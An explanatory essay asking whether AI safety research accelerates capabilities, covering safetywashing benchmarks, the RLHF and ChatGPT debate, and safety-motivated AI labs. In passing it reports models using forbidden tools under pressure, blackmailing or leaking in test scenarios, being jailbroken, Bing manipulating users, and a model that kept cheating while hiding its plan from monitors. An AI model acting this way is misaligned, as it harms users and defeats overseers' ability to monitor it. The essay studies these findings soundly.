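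The Redwood post says that this reasoning fails if the developer acts mainly to satisfy other people. A company under pressure from regulators or the public may choose measures that reassure them, whether or not those measures prevent a catastrophe. Researchers then have to ask which useful measures a company could be persuaded or compelled to adopt, which depends only partly on how much the measures would burden it. The post's author expects both situations to arise, and still thinks a few employees could prevent a good deal of harm by adopting methods that require little from the company, but has become more interested in persuading companies to make larger sacrifices.

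### Finding out which model applies

Which of these models fits real companies depends on how far safety concerns are holding them back, whether new methods make the most powerful systems more attractive to build, and whether companies keep their safety spending or their level of risk fixed. Trammell knew of no attempt to estimate risk compensation for existential risks. He also warned that a researcher who sees no change in the month after publishing a paper has learned little, because a company may take much longer to adjust its plans.

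## Can safety progress be measured apart from capability progress?

Trammell's model of risk compensation uses one number for safety work and another for capability. The two are harder to separate in real AI systems, because more capable systems often do better on safety tests too. Suppose a company's new AI system makes fewer false statements than its last one. The safety team may have found a way to make it more honest, or the company may have trained a larger system that knows more. If safety scores rise whenever systems become more capable, we can't tell from a higher score whether safety work achieved anything.

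A company could still advertise the higher score. Safetywashing means presenting ordinary capability progress, or business as usual, as progress on safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested which benchmarks make this possible.

### Ranking models by capability and by safety

Their method has three steps:

1. They made a table with a row for each model and a column for each of 12 capability benchmarks, such as MMLU, which consists of exam questions on many subjects. They rescaled every column to have the same average and spread.
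2. They calculated the *first principal component*, the weighted sum of the columns that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. A model's value on this component is its capability score.
3. They ranked the models by capability score and by their score on a safety benchmark, then calculated the rank correlation. It is 100% if the two orders are the same, −100% if one is the reverse of the other, and around zero if they are unrelated.

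For example, suppose five models, ranked from most to least capable, come second, first, third, fifth and fourth on a safety benchmark. Four of the models are one place away from their capability rank, and the rank correlation is 80%.

Ren and colleagues studied 27 base models, trained only to predict text, and 26 chat models, trained further to follow instructions. The component explained about 71% of the variation among the chat models, so a single number summarises their capabilities fairly well. The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. A safety benchmark with a similar correlation is about as closely tied to capability as another capability benchmark.

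The table shows some of the results for chat models. A higher score always means safer behaviour, so a negative correlation means that more capable models did worse.

| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising moral considerations | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
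| Giving answers that people prefer | Chatbot Arena | 62.1% |
| Treating groups equally in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| Avoiding stereotypes when facts are missing | BBQ Ambiguous | −37.3% |
| Behaving ethically in text adventure games | MACHIAVELLI | −49.9% |
| Not repeating a user's preferred answer | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
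| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

Researchers had used MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena to measure alignment, but their results resemble those of capability benchmarks. Around half of the safety benchmarks in the study correlated highly with capabilities. The WMDP result is almost true by definition, since a model that knows more biology will usually know more about dangerous biology.

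Tests with similar purposes could differ widely in their correlation with capability. The correlation was 65.5% for AdvGLUE, which tries to confuse models with typos and rewordings, but negative for all three jailbreak tests. The choice of formula for measuring calibration also mattered. A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy because it also rewards accuracy. A measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of 20.1%. Ren and colleagues concluded that researchers should measure and publish a benchmark's correlation with capability, because arguments about what a test measures are unreliable.

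But with only 26 models, a correlation weaker than about 39% in either direction could easily arise by chance. The study gives good evidence that ETHICS scores correlate with capability, but much weaker evidence that more capable chat models are easier to jailbreak.

### Results for newer models

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, compared 53 models, about half released after October 2024, on 56 benchmarks. They also found that ethics benchmarks track capability, and their main results held for both older and newer models. One version of BBQ, a test of bias, was more closely related to tests of reasoning than to other tests of bias. A typical question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell, but a model might answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly.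 The score on this test is often the only bias score that companies publish when they release a model.

Desai and colleagues also found that safety benchmarks with the same stated purpose often rank models differently. Some pairs of tests for bias, or for refusing harmful requests, produced unrelated or even opposite rankings. Tests that use a language model to grade the answers tended to produce similar rankings whatever they were supposed to measure. A safety benchmark's correlation with capability may therefore depend partly on how the answers are graded.

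Later studies have looked at *agents*, models that can use tools and carry out tasks. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) measured capability with two tests of knowledge. Capability had a 60% correlation with success at ordinary tasks. But in fictional scenarios where a model could blackmail someone or leak information, its correlation with good behaviour was −44% among 21 models. This weakened to −16% when Wang and colleagues added 19 more models, though they could not rule out chance as the reason for the change.

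Correlations from small groups of models are especially unreliable. Wang and colleagues had earlier found a correlation of −64% between two safety tests among seven models, which suggested that improving one kind of safety made another worse. Among 18 models, the correlation was 2%. A quarter of randomly chosen groups of seven had a correlation of at least 50%, positive or negative.

Correlations between benchmarks also depend on the range of models tested. *Benchmark Correlations*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports a median correlation of 73% between capability benchmarks, close to the average that Ren and colleagues found. Epoch AI warns that models released years apart will rank similarly on almost any test, which inflates the correlations. Ren and colleagues' chat models ranged from half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to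 more than 100 times as many, so the high correlations they found may be weak evidence about differences between the best models.

In *HearsayBench*, Iranmanesh, Lotfi and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models for advice on behalf of people with few options, such as a stateless person who risks detention by going to the police. Across all 15 models, the scores imply a rank correlation of about 87% between the overall quality of the advice and how safe it was to follow. Among the eight models with the best advice, the correlation is only about 14%. Claude Opus 4.8 gave much more practical advice than Claude Sonnet 4.6, but its advice was no safer. GPT-6.1-Sol gave safer advice than GPT-5.5, mostly because following it was less likely to get someone injured, arrested or killed.

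Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025) designed *PropensityBench* to separate what a model will do from what it can do. They gave each model a safe tool and a forbidden one, told it that both would complete the task, and made the safe tool return errors. They then sent increasingly urgent messages. OpenAI's o3 used the forbidden tool in 10.5% of scenarios and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in 79%, although both were among the strongest models of their time. Across all the models, the correlation between capability and use of the forbidden tool was near zero. The researchers measured capability by Chatbot Arena ratings, which others had used as a measure of alignment.

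*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), a review of 40 benchmarks, notes several that found more capable models easier to attack or more likely to misbehave on their own. Other researchers found that as Qwen2.5-VL grew from 7 to 72 billion parameters, it became much less likely to answer questions about images from the wording alone, but more likely to agree with users who were wrong about what an image showed.

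### What a correlation can and cannot show

A high correlation may mean that the benchmark is a poor test of safety, as with the version of BBQ that mainly tests reasoning. It may also mean that greater capability makes models somewhat safer. In *LPS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that operate computers, models that were better at following instructions generally behaved more safely. The trend was clearest among proprietary models, probably because of their safety training as well as their better reasoning and instruction-following. Models that anyone can download still sometimes acted on unchecked assumptions.

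If capability gains will solve a safety problem anyway, researchers can do more good by working on other problems. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a post by Ren and colleagues, therefore recommends working on problems that will persist as models improve. It also recommends looking for training techniques that make safety rise with capability. If researchers found such a technique and every company adopted it, safety and capability would be highly correlated because safety work had succeeded. So a high correlation is weak evidence that the work achieved nothing.

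The companies with the most money may do the most work on both safety and capability. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* raises a similar possibility about capability alone. Among newer models, the first principal component explains about half of the variation in scores. This could be because a single underlying ability improves performance on every task, or because developers work separately on every task their customers care about. Epoch AI found slight evidence for the second explanation in a smaller component on which Anthropic's models scored highly. These models were good at agentic tasks but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics, which fits the company's priorities. If the second explanation is right, safety scores could also rise with capability because developers paid for separate safety work.

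Ren and colleagues point out that a low correlation with capability does not prove that a benchmark is useful, because a test that gave models random scores would also have a correlation near zero. Wang and colleagues found a less obvious failure in R-Judge, a benchmark in which models label records of an agent's behaviour as safe or unsafe. A program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.69 out of 1, higher than five of the 21 models they tested, although it could not tell safe behaviour from unsafe.

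Correlations can also change. TruthfulQA scores were less closely correlated with capability among weaker models than among the chat models in the 2024 study, and Ren and colleagues expected the same to happen with sycophancy.

People also disagree about what safety means. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) argues that GPT-5 may be less safe than GPT-2 because GPT-5 could help design a weapon and GPT-2 could not. This is reasonable if safety depends on the harm a model could cause. But judging whether safety training worked requires knowing how GPT-5 would behave without that training.

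### Measuring the effect of the work

Researchers can test a safety method directly by applying it to one model and measuring safety and capability before and after, much as Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend. If the method raises a safety score from 60 to 70 and leaves capability unchanged, greater capability cannot explain the improvement. The Brier score can also help compare calibration methods on the same model. But Ren and colleagues warn that researchers tend to abandon such comparisons once a benchmark becomes popular, because using a stronger model raises scores more easily.

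Outsiders can instead compare similarly capable models from different companies. After adjusting for capability, Wang and colleagues found that differences between developers explained roughly a third of the variation in models' safety rankings in the blackmail and leaking scenarios, and more than half in jailbreak tests. Something other than general knowledge must have made some developers' models safer. Safety training may be the reason, but the study cannot show this because it included only a few models from each developer and its measure of capability left out skills such as planning.

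*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) proposes measuring how much effort it takes to bring models of different sizes up to the same standard of safety. It models the effort as proportional to N^α, where N is the model's size and α is estimated for each risk. If α is below 1, the effort grows more slowly than the model, while if α is above 1, it grows faster and safety takes up a growing share of a budget that rises in proportion to the model's size.

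Canale reanalysed data on small open models that researchers had trained to resist attacks. The computing power needed to keep the attacks' success rate below 10% grew with an α of 0.60, so a model ten times as large needed about four times as much. In a second study, of Qwen models with up to 72 billion parameters, the effort needed to correct false answers hardly changed with size. For sycophancy, the best estimate of α was 0.89, which means a model ten times as large would need nearly eight times the effort, but the estimate was too uncertain to establish whether α was below 1.

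This measure is more useful than a correlation for judging safety work because it shows how much work a given level of safety requires. However, α depends on the training method and the test. For some risks, the effort also grew faster among the larger models, so results from small models may underestimate the effort larger ones need. Canale makes no claim about the most capable models.

### Do capability researchers draw on safety research?

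None of these methods measures whether safety research speeds up capabilities. Suppose a technique invented for safety lets companies train much stronger models for the same money, and they all adopt it. If their models keep the same order on every test, the rank correlations will not change, however much the technique has sped up capabilities.

Citations could provide some evidence. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) compares how often papers in five areas of AI cite each other with how often they would if references were random. Computer vision papers, for example, cite other computer vision papers about 5.3 times as often as they would by chance. The same calculation could show how far capability papers draw on safety papers, but safety is not one of the five areas.

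Other studies of the safety literature have looked at co-authorship. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) finds that a chain of at most five co-authorships connects 23.6% of pairs of safety researchers, compared with 16.9% of pairs with one safety researcher and one ethics researcher. *What holds AI safety together?* maps the co-authors of 200 safety papers, and a commenter suggested studying citations next. No published study seems to have measured how often capability papers cite safety papers, or whether they now do so more often.

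There are now many safety papers with which to study how often capability research cites safety work. Safety papers made up 0.3% of the papers accepted at three leading machine learning conferences in 2019 and 8.3% in 2026, according to a count that used a language model to classify them. But researchers often cite work they did not rely on, and a company can use a safety technique in a product without publishing anything. A citation count would also not show how soon capability researchers would have found the same idea on their own.

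## What happened when safety methods were adopted by industry

It is easier to judge whether companies would have found a single technique without safety researchers than to judge the same for a whole literature. RLHF is the most disputed case, and the only one in which both critics and defenders have quantified the possible harm.

### How RLHF became part of a product

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to earn as much reward as it can. Somebody has to define what earns reward, which is hard for a task such as scrambling an egg. A program may also maximise a badly defined reward without doing what its designers wanted. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, linked this difficulty to worries that AI systems would pursue objectives that conflict with human values. Their method lets people define the reward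 by comparing examples:

1. The program attempts a task, and a person watches pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better clip in each pair.
2. A second program, the *reward model*, learns to predict these choices.
3. The first program trains to earn the reward that the reward model predicts, while people continue to compare new clips.

The reward model gives the two clips total scores r₁ and r₂. It then predicts that a person will prefer the first clip with probability exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)). If the scores are 2 and 1, the probability is about 73%.

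Simulated robots trained on 700 human comparisons per task performed nearly as well as those trained on the true reward. One learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. Results on Atari games were more mixed. When the researchers collected feedback only at the start of training, a program playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies.

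Christiano and colleagues also described the method as a step towards practical applications, and they cited a long line of work on learning from human ratings, which they mainly scaled up. The method's commercial potential was therefore visible in 2017, and other researchers already had the basic idea.

OpenAI later applied the method to GPT-3, a language model that often failed to follow instructions. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors to write example answers and rank the model's outputs. They first trained GPT-3 to imitate the examples, then trained it to score well on a reward model based on the rankings. The contractors preferred the outputs of the resulting model, InstructGPT, to those of GPT-3, even when InstructGPT had 1.3 billion parameters and GPT-3 had 175 billion.

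InstructGPT was safer than GPT-3 in some respects. In tasks such as summarising a document, it made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. When prompted to be respectful, it produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs. But it was no less biased, and when prompted to be toxic, it was much more toxic than GPT-3.

The final stage of training used less than 2% as much computing power as the original training of GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, investing in alignment was more cost-effective than training larger models. They presented this as good news for safety, because companies are more likely to adopt a cheap method. The finding, published about eight months before ChatGPT's release, also gave companies a strong business reason to invest in alignment.

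OpenAI (2022) trained ChatGPT with the same methods as InstructGPT but slightly different data, including conversations in which trainers played both the user and the assistant. The company credited RLHF with substantial reductions in harmful and untruthful outputs. By January 2023, two months after its launch, ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users.

### Christiano's defence

Paul Christiano defended his work on RLHF in early 2023, two years after leaving OpenAI. He had never expected the basic method to be enough for very powerful AI, because people may be unable to judge the consequences of such a system's actions, and it might behave well until it can do damage too quickly for anyone to stop it. He wanted to develop methods that address these problems, such as debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge. These methods also depend on expensive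 human judgements. Before 2017, most machine learning researchers he spoke to thought training AI on such judgements was impractical, but RLHF showed that it could work.

Christiano also argued that others would have developed RLHF once it became profitable. He believed that the team led by John Schulman had built ChatGPT. Schulman was a reinforcement learning specialist who had turned to language models after GPT-3, and Christiano thought he would have used RLHF or something equally good anyway.

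Safety researchers are a small part of the field and are not trying to speed it up, so they should usually account for little of its progress. Christiano made a "wild" guess that his work from 2017 to 2020 sped up progress in those years by a few tenths of a percent, and perhaps brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disputed much of this in the comments. He noted that Schulman also cared about safety and might have dropped the work if someone had persuaded him that it was removing an obstacle to selling AI. He also said that no other capabilities-focused laboratory had set up its own RLHF system, apart from Anthropic, many of whose staff had come from OpenAI. In fact, DeepMind had described Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF, two months before ChatGPT was released. But Geoffrey Irving, a senior member of the Sparrow team, had previously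 led work on RLHF at OpenAI, so Sparrow doesn't show that a rival would have developed the technique without safety researchers.

Habryka also recalled that people who worked on RLHF used to argue that it might not happen without them. Christiano replied that he had always expected someone to develop it, and that the benefit was having it sooner, so researchers could start on harder problems. This answer is consistent, but it makes the value of the work depend on what researchers did with the extra time. Christiano conceded that most follow-up methods did not work well with GPT-3. He had expected debate and similar methods to show interesting results on models about 100 times smaller than they turned out to need. He thinks the best argument that his work had little impact is that researchers could have worked on something else and waited for others to develop RLHF.

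Christiano does not think improving RLHF automatically counts as alignment research. *What just happened?*, a historical essay, goes much further, arguing that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic twisted the concept of alignment research towards boosting capabilities. Its author admits to once downvoting an earlier post on the subject, probably out of fear that the alignment community would alienate OpenAI. If others felt the same, the lack of public criticism before ChatGPT is only weak evidence that people in the field thought the work was harmless.

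### Looking for a ChatGPT without RLHF

Comparing the same chatbot with and without RLHF would help settle the dispute, and two of OpenAI's models come fairly close to allowing that. text-davinci-002 learned by imitating good answers, while text-davinci-003 used RLHF and came out in the same week as ChatGPT, as VentureBeat reported. *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested both on nine kinds of language task, such as deciding whether a film review is positive. The RLHF model did about as well as the other on most tasks and worse on some.

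This fits Christiano's view that imitation works nearly as well. But these tasks have right answers, and RLHF may matter more for open-ended requests. In Ouyang and colleagues' data, open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of requests, and classification and question answering only about 18%. When contractors judged answers to requests like these, they preferred InstructGPT 73% of the time over a model of the same size trained only to imitate examples. Test scores are also a poor guide to how a model will behave when users try to provoke it, and that behavior can affect a company's reputation.

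The comparison is also flawed because both models learned from human feedback. Some of the answers that text-davinci-002 imitated came from models and had received top marks from human reviewers. OpenAI may also have trained the two models on different data.

Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, seemed to provide a more dramatic comparison. After its launch in February 2023, it insisted on false claims and tried to persuade users to leave their spouses. Microsoft confirmed that it ran on an early version of GPT-4, a much stronger model than the one behind the original ChatGPT (Fortune, 2023). One outside analyst had argued that Microsoft rushed the chatbot out with little or no RLHF. Habryka concluded that RLHF could determine whether a product was economically viable.

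However, a Microsoft manager later mentioned using versions with RLHF, and the company did not say clearly how it had trained the original. The chatbot also repeated itself in ways that earlier models without RLHF did not, so Microsoft may have done the rest of the training badly. In long conversations the chatbot lost track of who had said what, and it read live search results that included posts about its own strange behaviour. Any of these could explain some of the difference from ChatGPT. Microsoft kept the chatbot running and limited the length of conversations, which suggests that a company could sell a badly behaved model while it worked on the problems.

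### How many weeks did ChatGPT cost?

Habryka estimated that ChatGPT had the same effect as an extra $10 billion of investment in AI capabilities, partly because it set off a race between Google and Microsoft. He attributed at least half of that effect to RLHF. Christiano objected that people could make similar claims about GPT-3, better chips, Google's decisions and many other causes, and that together the claimed effects would add up to far more than the actual variation in investment.

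This objection is weaker than it seems. If a company could not have existed without both of its founders, its whole effect depended on each of them, so their individual effects add up to twice the company's. Independent causes also partly cancel out. A hundred causes that each move investment up or down by $10 billion would typically move the total by about $100 billion, rather than $1 trillion. Christiano himself pointed this out in defence of Habryka's estimate.

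Habryka and Christiano came closer to agreement once Habryka explained that he was counting all investment in AI, which he put at $200 billion to $500 billion for 2023. Against that total, an extra $10 billion was a rise of 2% to 5%, which Christiano was probably happy to accept. Christiano guessed that such a rise would bring forward artificial general intelligence by one to two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only a year. Overall, he thought that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed artificial general intelligence by one to four weeks.

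Habryka thought this money would do three to five times as much to speed up AI as other AI investment, because more of it would go directly towards general intelligence. Multiplying one to two weeks by three to five gives three to ten weeks. His own estimate was 8 to 16 weeks, because he also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had changed the race much more.

Both estimates are rough guesses about the effect of releasing ChatGPT, not the effect of RLHF. If RLHF was responsible for half of that effect, Habryka's range becomes four to eight weeks and Christiano's half a week to two weeks. Christiano would attribute much less than half to RLHF, because he thinks a chatbot trained only to imitate good conversations would have had a very similar effect. He attributes most of ChatGPT's impact to its being free and convenient, and to the public not having realised how good language models had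 become.

### Judging the steps instead of the answer

People using RLHF usually judge a model's finished answer. In *process supervision*, they judge each step of its reasoning, so that the model cannot earn full reward by reaching the right answer through bad reasoning. In 2023 OpenAI researchers trained one reward model on about 800,000 judgements of individual steps in mathematical solutions, and another on whether final answers were correct. They used each to choose among many attempted solutions to each problem. The reward model trained on steps picked a correct solution for 78% of problems, and the other for 72%.

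Researchers call the performance or money lost by making a model safer an *alignment tax*. The OpenAI team said process supervision had a negative alignment tax, because it made the model both safer and more capable. A critic of safety work would call the same result a capabilities externality.

OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering. There is little public evidence that process supervision led to them, and OpenAI published few details of how it trained o1. The Chinese company DeepSeek built a strong rival model, R1, without relying on process supervision. In early 2025, it reported that it had mainly rewarded correct final answers and that its attempts to use reward models that judge individual steps had not worked.

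The safety benefit also looks less certain than it did in 2023. In 2025, OpenAI researchers penalised a model whenever its written reasoning included a plan to cheat on a task. The model often continued to cheat but stopped writing down the plan. Many safety researchers now prefer not to train on a model's reasoning, so that they can still read it for warning signs.

### Interpretability and the design of new models

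In 2022 Anthropic researchers studied *induction heads*, components that help a language model continue patterns it has already seen. If "Harry Potter" appears early in a text, an induction head makes "Potter" more likely after the next "Harry". Later that year, academic researchers used a test based on this work to evaluate existing alternatives to the transformer, the standard architecture for language models. The alternatives did badly, so the researchers designed a new component, H3, to fix the weakness. A small model that combined H3 with two ordinary transformer layers predicted text slightly better than a comparable transformer.

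Here interpretability clearly influenced a model's design. But the H3 researchers also used an older test of whether a model can recall paired items, which revealed a similar weakness. They might well have designed the same model without Anthropic's work, perhaps somewhat later.

Companies also have commercial reasons to understand why their models fail, so some sceptics doubt that the safety community made interpretability research start much earlier or grow much faster. If they are right, the community deserves less blame for the capability gains and less credit for any safety benefits.

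### Danger tests as advertisements

Testers measure how well models write software without supervision, partly because this ability could help an AI system act independently of its makers or speed up AI research. In August 2024 OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems, as part of its work on tracking catastrophic risks. Its safety staff treated a higher score as a sign of greater risk. Two months later Anthropic announced an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and advertised its rise on the test from 33% to 49%, which gave customers a reason to buy the model.

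The test is a cleaned-up version of an academic benchmark. Companies had been advertising their scores on the original for months, so the new version probably gave them little extra publicity. Its effect on research is harder to judge, because a more reliable test also helps engineers see which changes improve a model.

METR's charts of *time horizons* raise the same problem. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In March 2025 METR reported that time horizons had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. The charts helped persuade many people that dangerous AI might arrive soon. In January 2026 the venture capital firm Sequoia used the same trend to encourage entrepreneurs to start companies around AI agents. METR could not have warned the public without also informing investors. Nobody seems to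 have estimated how much investment followed or how much extra caution the charts produced.

### What a full estimate would need

To judge whether a technique did good overall, someone has to estimate how much safety it added and subtract the estimated harm from bringing dangerous AI forward. That harm is the number of weeks the technique brought it forward multiplied by the harm per week.

Suppose RLHF lowered the chance of a catastrophe by 0.05 percentage points, and each week of speed-up raised it by 0.01 points (both figures are invented). RLHF would have done good overall if the speed-up was two weeks, which would add 0.02 points, but harm if it was eight weeks, which would add 0.08. If each week added only 0.001 points, RLHF would have done good in both cases, and if each week added 0.1 points, it would have done harm in both. Habryka and Christiano argued carefully about the number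 of weeks, but nobody has made a comparably serious estimate of how much RLHF lowered the risk or how much each week of speed-up raised it.

The harm from each lost week depends on what people would have done with it. Christiano thinks losing a week in 2018 did little harm, because few people were doing anything to reduce the risk. He also suspects that if safety researchers had held RLHF back, the public and investors would have underestimated AI for longer, and spending would then have risen more abruptly. Habryka worries more about the number of companies that ChatGPT drew into the race. He thinks Microsoft and Google were less careful than the labs that led before them, and that their heavy investment in AI makes regulation harder to pass. Another participant in the discussion thought the shock of ChatGPT might make the public more willing to support regulation.

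The safety benefit of RLHF is just as uncertain. In 2019 some researchers expected that making a model behave as well as GPT-4 later did would require much more elaborate methods, such as debate, but RLHF turned out to be enough. This success counts in RLHF's favour if the same approach helps to align stronger systems, but much less so if those systems learn to produce answers that only look good to the people judging them.

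One defender of safety research has proposed a rough formula for the whole field. The harm from capabilities externalities, as a share of the value of safety work, is A × B × C:

- A is the number of safety researchers as a share of all AI researchers, perhaps 1% to 10%.
- B is how much a safety researcher speeds up capabilities compared with someone working on them directly, perhaps 10%.
- C is how many times worse it is to speed up capabilities by a month than it is good to speed up safety research by a month, perhaps 10.

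With these figures, the harm cancels 1% to 10% of the benefit. If safety researchers speed up capabilities as much as capability researchers do, B is 100% and the harm cancels 10% to 100% of the benefit. Some critics think good alignment researchers speed up capabilities ten times as much as capability researchers do, which would make the harm one to ten times the benefit.

The formula shows where the two sides disagree, but B is an average. If most projects have no effect on capabilities and one in a hundred has an enormous effect, the average is little help in deciding whether a particular project is worth doing. The formula also assumes that the research makes AI safer, and if it doesn't, even a small speed-up is a net loss.

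### Research that nobody did

Trying not to help capabilities also hinders safety research. The same defender guessed that avoiding 30% of safety topics would do at least two to four times as much harm as shrinking all safety research by 30%, because researchers would crowd into the remaining topics and get in each other's way. The top of that range cannot be literally right, since four times 30% is more than the field's entire output, but the reasoning is sound if the avoided topics include some of the best ones.

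People rarely hear about researchers' decisions to withhold ideas that might advance capabilities. In early 2023, one research group discussed how language models were limited because they had no space to work through a problem, as a person would on paper. The group also saw how software built around a model could help it carry out longer tasks. They expected these ideas to advance capabilities, so they did not publish them and continued with theoretical work. One member later complained that researchers get almost no credit for such restraint, although publishing might have made the group larger and better known.

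Their silence may have delayed very little, because other developers released popular programs for turning language models into agents that spring. But nobody can count the ideas that safety researchers kept to themselves, while RLHF is famous because it helped to create a successful product. Anyone who generalises from published techniques alone will therefore overestimate how often safety researchers advance capabilities.

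More broadly, Christiano worries that a field that avoids everything useful to industry might also avoid most engineering. Its members would then have little practice turning theoretical ideas into working systems, and might be unable to implement a better alignment method if they found one.

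## Did people worried about AI start and speed up the race?

Safety researchers may have sped up AI more by helping to found companies than by inventing techniques. People who feared powerful AI helped start DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, which all went on to build it. Whether this did harm depends on how soon others would have done the same and how they would have behaved.

### DeepMind's first investors

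In 2010 DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis, Mustafa Suleyman and Shane Legg, were looking for money to build artificial general intelligence, a goal few investors took seriously. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) reports that all three had a connection to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was already warning about the dangers of AI, and that Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis to the venture capitalist Peter Thiel. Thiel and his firm invested £1.4 million (about $2.25 million) and became DeepMind's first major investor. Elon Musk invested after Hassabis told him that dangerous machines could follow people to Mars. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds AI safety work, later held about 1% of the company through an investment fund.

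DeepMind's founders believed they were well placed to protect the world because they understood the risks. When they sold the company to Google for $650 million, they insisted on a ban on military uses and an independent board to oversee any AGI. Facebook offered the founders more money but would not accept these conditions.

Yudkowsky's introduction may have mattered a great deal, because so few people would fund a company like DeepMind in 2010. But Hassabis had spent a year preparing to meet Thiel and might have reached him another way. Large companies also had other reasons to invest in AI. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and two students built a program that was surprisingly good at recognising objects in pictures, then auctioned their services. Google won with a bid of $44 million, after Baidu and Microsoft helped push up the price. So companies would have competed for AI researchers even without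 DeepMind, though they might not have competed to build AGI.

### Fear of Google and the founding of OpenAI

*Book review*, a discussion of Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, suggests that Musk may have prompted Google to buy the company by boasting about his investment in it to Larry Page, Google's chief executive. Musk also tried to buy DeepMind himself but lost to Google.

In May 2015 Sam Altman, who ran a start-up programme, wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". In the same email, published in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, Altman proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit. Musk worried that Hassabis might create an "AGI dictatorship", according to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal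 a long history of mistrust*.

In a November 2015 email that OpenAI later published, Altman planned to require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity. The launch announcement, reprinted in *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), described a nonprofit with no need to make money. By 2019 OpenAI had set up a for-profit company and taken $1 billion from Microsoft.

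Fear of AI was clearly one of the founders' motives, but so was rivalry. Musk had recently lost DeepMind to Page and argued with him about whether machines should replace people. Nobody can say whether Musk would have paid for a rival laboratory if he hadn't heard the warnings about AI.

### The 2017 grant

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended a grant of $30 million to OpenAI over three years. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director at the time, joined OpenAI's board. OpenAI had asked about money for safety research. Open Philanthropy proposed general support instead, although it knew that OpenAI mostly worked on making AI more capable.

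Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than the money. It reasoned that if AI transformed the world within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than groups working only on reducing risk. It expected a board seat to let it argue for safety there, and a close relationship to make safety research more respectable elsewhere. Its published case for the grant does not discuss whether the grant might speed up AI. Open Philanthropy disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei and lived with her brother Dario and Paul Christiano, two OpenAI researchers who also advised Open Philanthropy.

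In *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, Hoffman objected at the time that OpenAI was presenting ordinary capability research as a path to safe superintelligence. Hoffman argued that this would divert money and attention from groups working directly on the problem.

Open Philanthropy's grant was large for OpenAI. Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024) reports that the nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. If those figures include the whole grant, it was roughly a fifth of the total.

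People still disagree about what the grant changed. In *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, an EA Forum discussion, a participant who had talked to Karnofsky put the chance that OpenAI would not have started without the grant at "effectively 0%". OpenAI was already more than a year old when it got the money. The participant thought that without the grant, OpenAI would most likely have run short of money sooner and created its for-profit company earlier. If so, the grant may have delayed OpenAI's commercialization.

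Another participant compared AI research to drawing balls from an urn. Suppose each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing a model impressive enough to attract a large investor. With $105 million, OpenAI would have had a 65% chance of success, and an extra $30 million would have raised it to 74%. A participant who had served on the board of Vicarious, another AI company, disliked the analogy. Vicarious had raised money on a good story and small milestones, so OpenAI might not have needed a spectacular result. The grant may have sped OpenAI up somewhat under either view, but neither supports the claim that OpenAI depended on it.

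Open Philanthropy planned to judge the grant partly by whether OpenAI's activities had changed. According to the forum discussion, Karnofsky encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance, but it is hard to tell what effect one board member had.

### GPT-3, scaling laws and Anthropic

Dario Amodei co-led the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3. This work grew partly out of safety research, according to the journalist Karen Hao, whose history of OpenAI is the main source for his role. Amodei wanted a model capable enough to discuss human values with people and learn from their feedback through RLHF.

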